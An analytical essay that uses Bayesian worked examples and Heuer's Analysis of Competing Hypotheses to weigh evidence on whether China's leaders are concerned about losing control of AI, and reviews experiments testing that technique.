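Suppose a concerned government would use a phrase about keeping AI under human control with a probability of 0.9, and an unconcerned one with a probability of 0.6, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 100 governments are concerned and 200 are not, 90 of the concerned ones and 120 of the others would use the phrase. Concerned governments would then make up 43% of those that use it, compared with 33% of all 300.

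Suppose that officials use the phrase five times. A reader who treats the five uses as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and reaches 79%. A reader who treats them as copies of one approved formula multiplies once and stays at 43%. Both readers have seen the same texts and would give each text the same weight on its own.

The right probability is probably a little above 43%, because a later speaker could have dropped the phrase. If each of the four later uses was 95% likely given real concern and 90% likely without it, the reader would end up at 48%.

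An act that is hard to fake is much stronger evidence. Suppose a concerned government has a 30% chance of taking some expensive precaution, and an unconcerned one has a 5% chance. Among the 300 governments, 30 concerned and 10 unconcerned ones would take it, so taking it raises the chance that a government is really concerned to 75%. Not taking it lowers the chance only to 27%, because most concerned governments wouldn't take it either.

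This result depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that an unconcerned government would take the precaution. If that chance were 0.15, perhaps because the government wanted to tighten censorship or get chips in return, the precaution would raise the probability that the government is concerned only to 50%. Many disagreements about the Chinese evidence are about how likely an unconcerned government would be to take the same precautions.

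### Different starting points

People who follow China closely start from different estimates, and the 33% used here is invented, so the table repeats the calculation with other starting estimates.

| Chance of real concern at the start | After one use of the phrase | After five uses, wrongly treated as independent | After the costly act | If the act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 40% | 8% |
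| 33% | 43% | 79% | 75% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 86% | 42% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 96% | 75% |

In every row, the act moves the reader much further than the phrase does, but treating copies of the phrase as independent evidence makes the phrase look about as strong as the act.

Whether a reader ends up thinking real concern is more likely than not depends on how likely they thought it was beforehand. One use of the phrase changes the conclusion only for readers who start between 40% and 50%, while the act changes it for anyone who starts between about 14% and 50%. The absence of the act changes it only for readers who start between 50% and 58%, so readers with strong views either way can reasonably keep them if Beijing does nothing.

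### The evidence against the four readings

The next table applies the same reasoning to the real evidence, without numbers. A plus means the evidence is noticeably more likely under that reading than under the others, a minus means it is noticeably less likely, and an empty cell means there is little difference. The marks are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

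| Evidence | 1. Worried, ranks it high | 2. Worried, ranks it lower | 3. Mainly instrumental | 4. No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The national emergency plan adds AI security (February 2025) | + | + | − | |
| The Five-Year Plan leaves out loss of control (March 2026) | − | | + | + |
| Xi encourages open-source AI in the speech that mentions loss of control (July 2026) | − | | | |
| The security minister leaves loss of control off his list of AI risks, while an internet regulator includes it (September 2026) | − | | | + |
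| Xi asks for coordination on AI risk three days after new American chip restrictions (November 2026) | | | − | |
| The Party's theoretical journal warns that AI could threaten human survival, without calling for a slowdown (November 2026) | | + | − | |
| No rule in force seems to require tests for loss of control (December 2026) | − | | + | |

Some well-known items are missing because they fit all four readings about equally well. They include China's signature at Bletchley, Xi's letter to Andrew Yao, the often-repeated phrase about human control, and the foreign ministry's reply to Dario Amodei.

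The first reading fits the evidence worst. A single item can count against one reading while barely separating the other three. To illustrate with invented numbers for the last row, suppose a reader starts by giving each reading a 25% chance, and the lack of a binding rule has a probability of 0.3 under the first reading, 0.7 under the second, 0.8 under the third and 0.7 under the fourth. The chances then become 12%, 28%, 32% and 28%.

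Repeating this calculation for all four minuses in the first column would wrongly treat them as independent. Chinese regulators' habit of starting with general principles could explain both the gap in the Five-Year Plan and the lack of a binding rule, so those two rows together may provide little more evidence than one.

The three points against the instrumental reading are also weaker than they look, because each has another possible explanation, such as Xi's wish to protect a trade deal in November. All three explanations would have to be true to remove these points entirely, which is possible but not the most likely outcome.

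The second and fourth readings have no minuses, partly because they are vague. Leaders who are worried but unwilling to give up much could do many different things, and leaders without a settled view could do almost anything. Because each reading spreads its probability over many outcomes, it deserves less credit when one of them happens. Some outcomes would still count against the second reading, such as Beijing accepting a large sacrifice for the sake of control, or doing nothing about the danger even where precautions required little sacrifice.

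The combined evidence should move an open-minded reader well away from the first reading and somewhat away from the third. It does little to help the reader choose between the second and the fourth.

### The technique behind the table

The table is a modified version of the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then look for evidence to support it. They usually find plenty, and don't notice that most of it would fit other explanations too.

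His chapter on the technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes eight steps. Analysts list every reasonable hypothesis, then the evidence, including any that is missing. They make a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis. They remove items that fit every hypothesis. Next they work down each column and try to reject that hypothesis. They check how far the result depends on a few items, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would show their conclusions were wrong.

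Heuer compares uninformative evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. His main example is a made-up analysis of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help answer that question, because he might promise either course and take the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do help, because they would be more likely if he were planning to retaliate.

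The weakest part of Heuer's method is its rule for reaching a conclusion. Heuer treats the hypothesis with the fewest minuses as probably the most likely and gives the pluses far less weight, though he calls the count only a rough ranking. In later versions, analysts score each item from −2 to +2 and add up only the negative scores. A hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts then ranks below one that almost no evidence supports or contradicts. The rule may draw on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. It works for a claim like "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but hardly any single fact could refute the claim that China's leaders are worried.

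Intelligence agencies adopted the technique widely without testing it much. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgements about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 American law required analysts to use structured methods like it. Most of the careful experiments came more than a decade later.

### What the experiments found

In one of the best-known studies, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle about a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were among its members. Half, chosen at random, had just learned the technique and had to use it. The others worked however they liked.

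The trained analysts did no better than the untrained group. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained group, a gap that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

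The technique did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were useful for identifying the tribe, but it didn't improve their answers. The correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68 for trained analysts, against 0.17 for the untrained group.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, found that 36% of analysts trained in this technique and 33% of untrained analysts picked the right tribe, when guessing would have given 25%. The analysts' written work suggests some reasons for these results. Only 12% of the trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of the untrained ones. The technique has no step for starting probabilities, so people who follow it may forget them. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied on negative evidence alone, as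 they had been taught, so the experiment tested what people do after half a day's training, which may differ from what Heuer intended.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports another experiment, in which the technique didn't help people deal with overlapping evidence. According to a later paper by two of the three, users tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. Someone who gives each repetition of a set phrase such as "human control" its own row in the grid could easily make the same mistake.

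Defenders of the technique can object that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages, so *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested it on vaguer evidence. The 227 participants, all Canadian graduates, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using evidence that included words like "likely" and informants with reliability grades. These cases had no known answer, so the experiment tested whether the judgements were consistent, not whether they were right. Participants who used the technique were no more consistent than the others, and they gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side.

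In a German experiment, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether the technique keeps people from favouring the side that hired them. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's testimony, and told each one that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's credibility more than those working for the prosecution side. Using the technique made no significant difference to this gap, or to how credible participants found the testimony. But the comparison group was also told to consider alternative hypotheses, as German courts require, so the experiment mainly tested whether the technique's grid adds anything to that instruction.

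Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the technique as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might help. The review is not an independent check on the experiments described above, because Mandel worked on all of them except the German study, whose results were no more encouraging.

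### What is left of the technique

The experiments give little reason to trust a verdict reached by counting minuses. But comparing each item with every hypothesis seems to help people notice which evidence is useful, which is some reason to keep the grid. The table of Chinese evidence is meant only to help readers notice this. A written grid also lets critics point to the exact mark they disagree with, although the experiments did not test whether that leads to better answers.

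The criticism also applies to the likelihood ratios in the worked example, because Bayes's theorem, the rule used above for updating odds, can't correct bad estimates. Karvetski and his colleagues also tested a method based on the theorem, and it didn't improve accuracy.

Simple training in that kind of arithmetic may still help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that 43 analysts gave more coherent probabilities after brief instruction that used counts of cases, much like the 300 governments. The share who consistently chose the option they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, however, and the analysts took the second test immediately after the lesson.

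Combining several people's estimates worked better. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each British analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across all 50 analysts. This cut the average error by 61%, and groups of just three achieved most of the gain from averaging. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, which makes some of that gain less impressive. But only averaging the analysts' estimates helped put the four tribes in the right order.

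Three people could separately fill in the table for the question about China, using probabilities instead of pluses and minuses, and average the results. It would help if they didn't all study AI safety, because averaging would not remove a bias they all shared. The specialists who interpreted the April 2025 study session mostly found what their own work had prepared them to look for.

### What to make of silence

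Several marks in the table rest on things that China's leaders have not said or done. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true and, if they don't see it, why not. The expected statement or action may not have happened, outsiders may not normally be able to observe it, the government may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked for it.

China's leaders rarely talk in detail about any technology, so their silence about how an AI system might escape human control is weak evidence that they are unconcerned. A public explanation of the problem would be much stronger evidence that they are concerned. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a concerned leadership has a 10% chance of explaining the problem in public in a given year, and an unconcerned one a 2% chance. A reader who starts out 33% confident that the leaders are concerned should go down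 to 31% after a year of silence, or up to 71% if they explain it.

Silence is stronger evidence in a place where a mention would be normal, such as the Five-Year Plan. If a concerned leadership had a 50% chance of mentioning loss of control there and an unconcerned one had a 10% chance, the lack of a mention would lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the leadership is concerned from 33% to 22%.

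The best comparison is with what the same leaders say about other dangers in the same kind of document. Xi has spoken bluntly to the Politburo about natural disasters, but that comparison is imperfect because those disasters strike China every year. It would be fairer to compare AI with another danger that hasn't happened yet, such as an engineered pandemic. If the leaders describe that danger vividly and AI only in general terms, their restraint about AI would be stronger evidence of how seriously they take it.

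Outsiders should also distinguish between an act that didn't happen and one they haven't heard about. In the worked example, a reader who knows that the government took no costly precaution lowers their estimate from 33% to 27%. If outsiders would learn of such a precaution half the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 30%. For example, Chinese regulators appeared to take no action after the Kimi K3 incident, but they may have acted without outsiders learning of it.

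The same omission in several texts can come from a single decision, just as a repeated phrase can. If China's leaders have decided not to discuss loss of control over AI in detail, readouts, plans, speeches and newspaper commentaries will all lack that detail. A reader who counts each omission as separate evidence will become far too confident that nobody in Beijing is worried.
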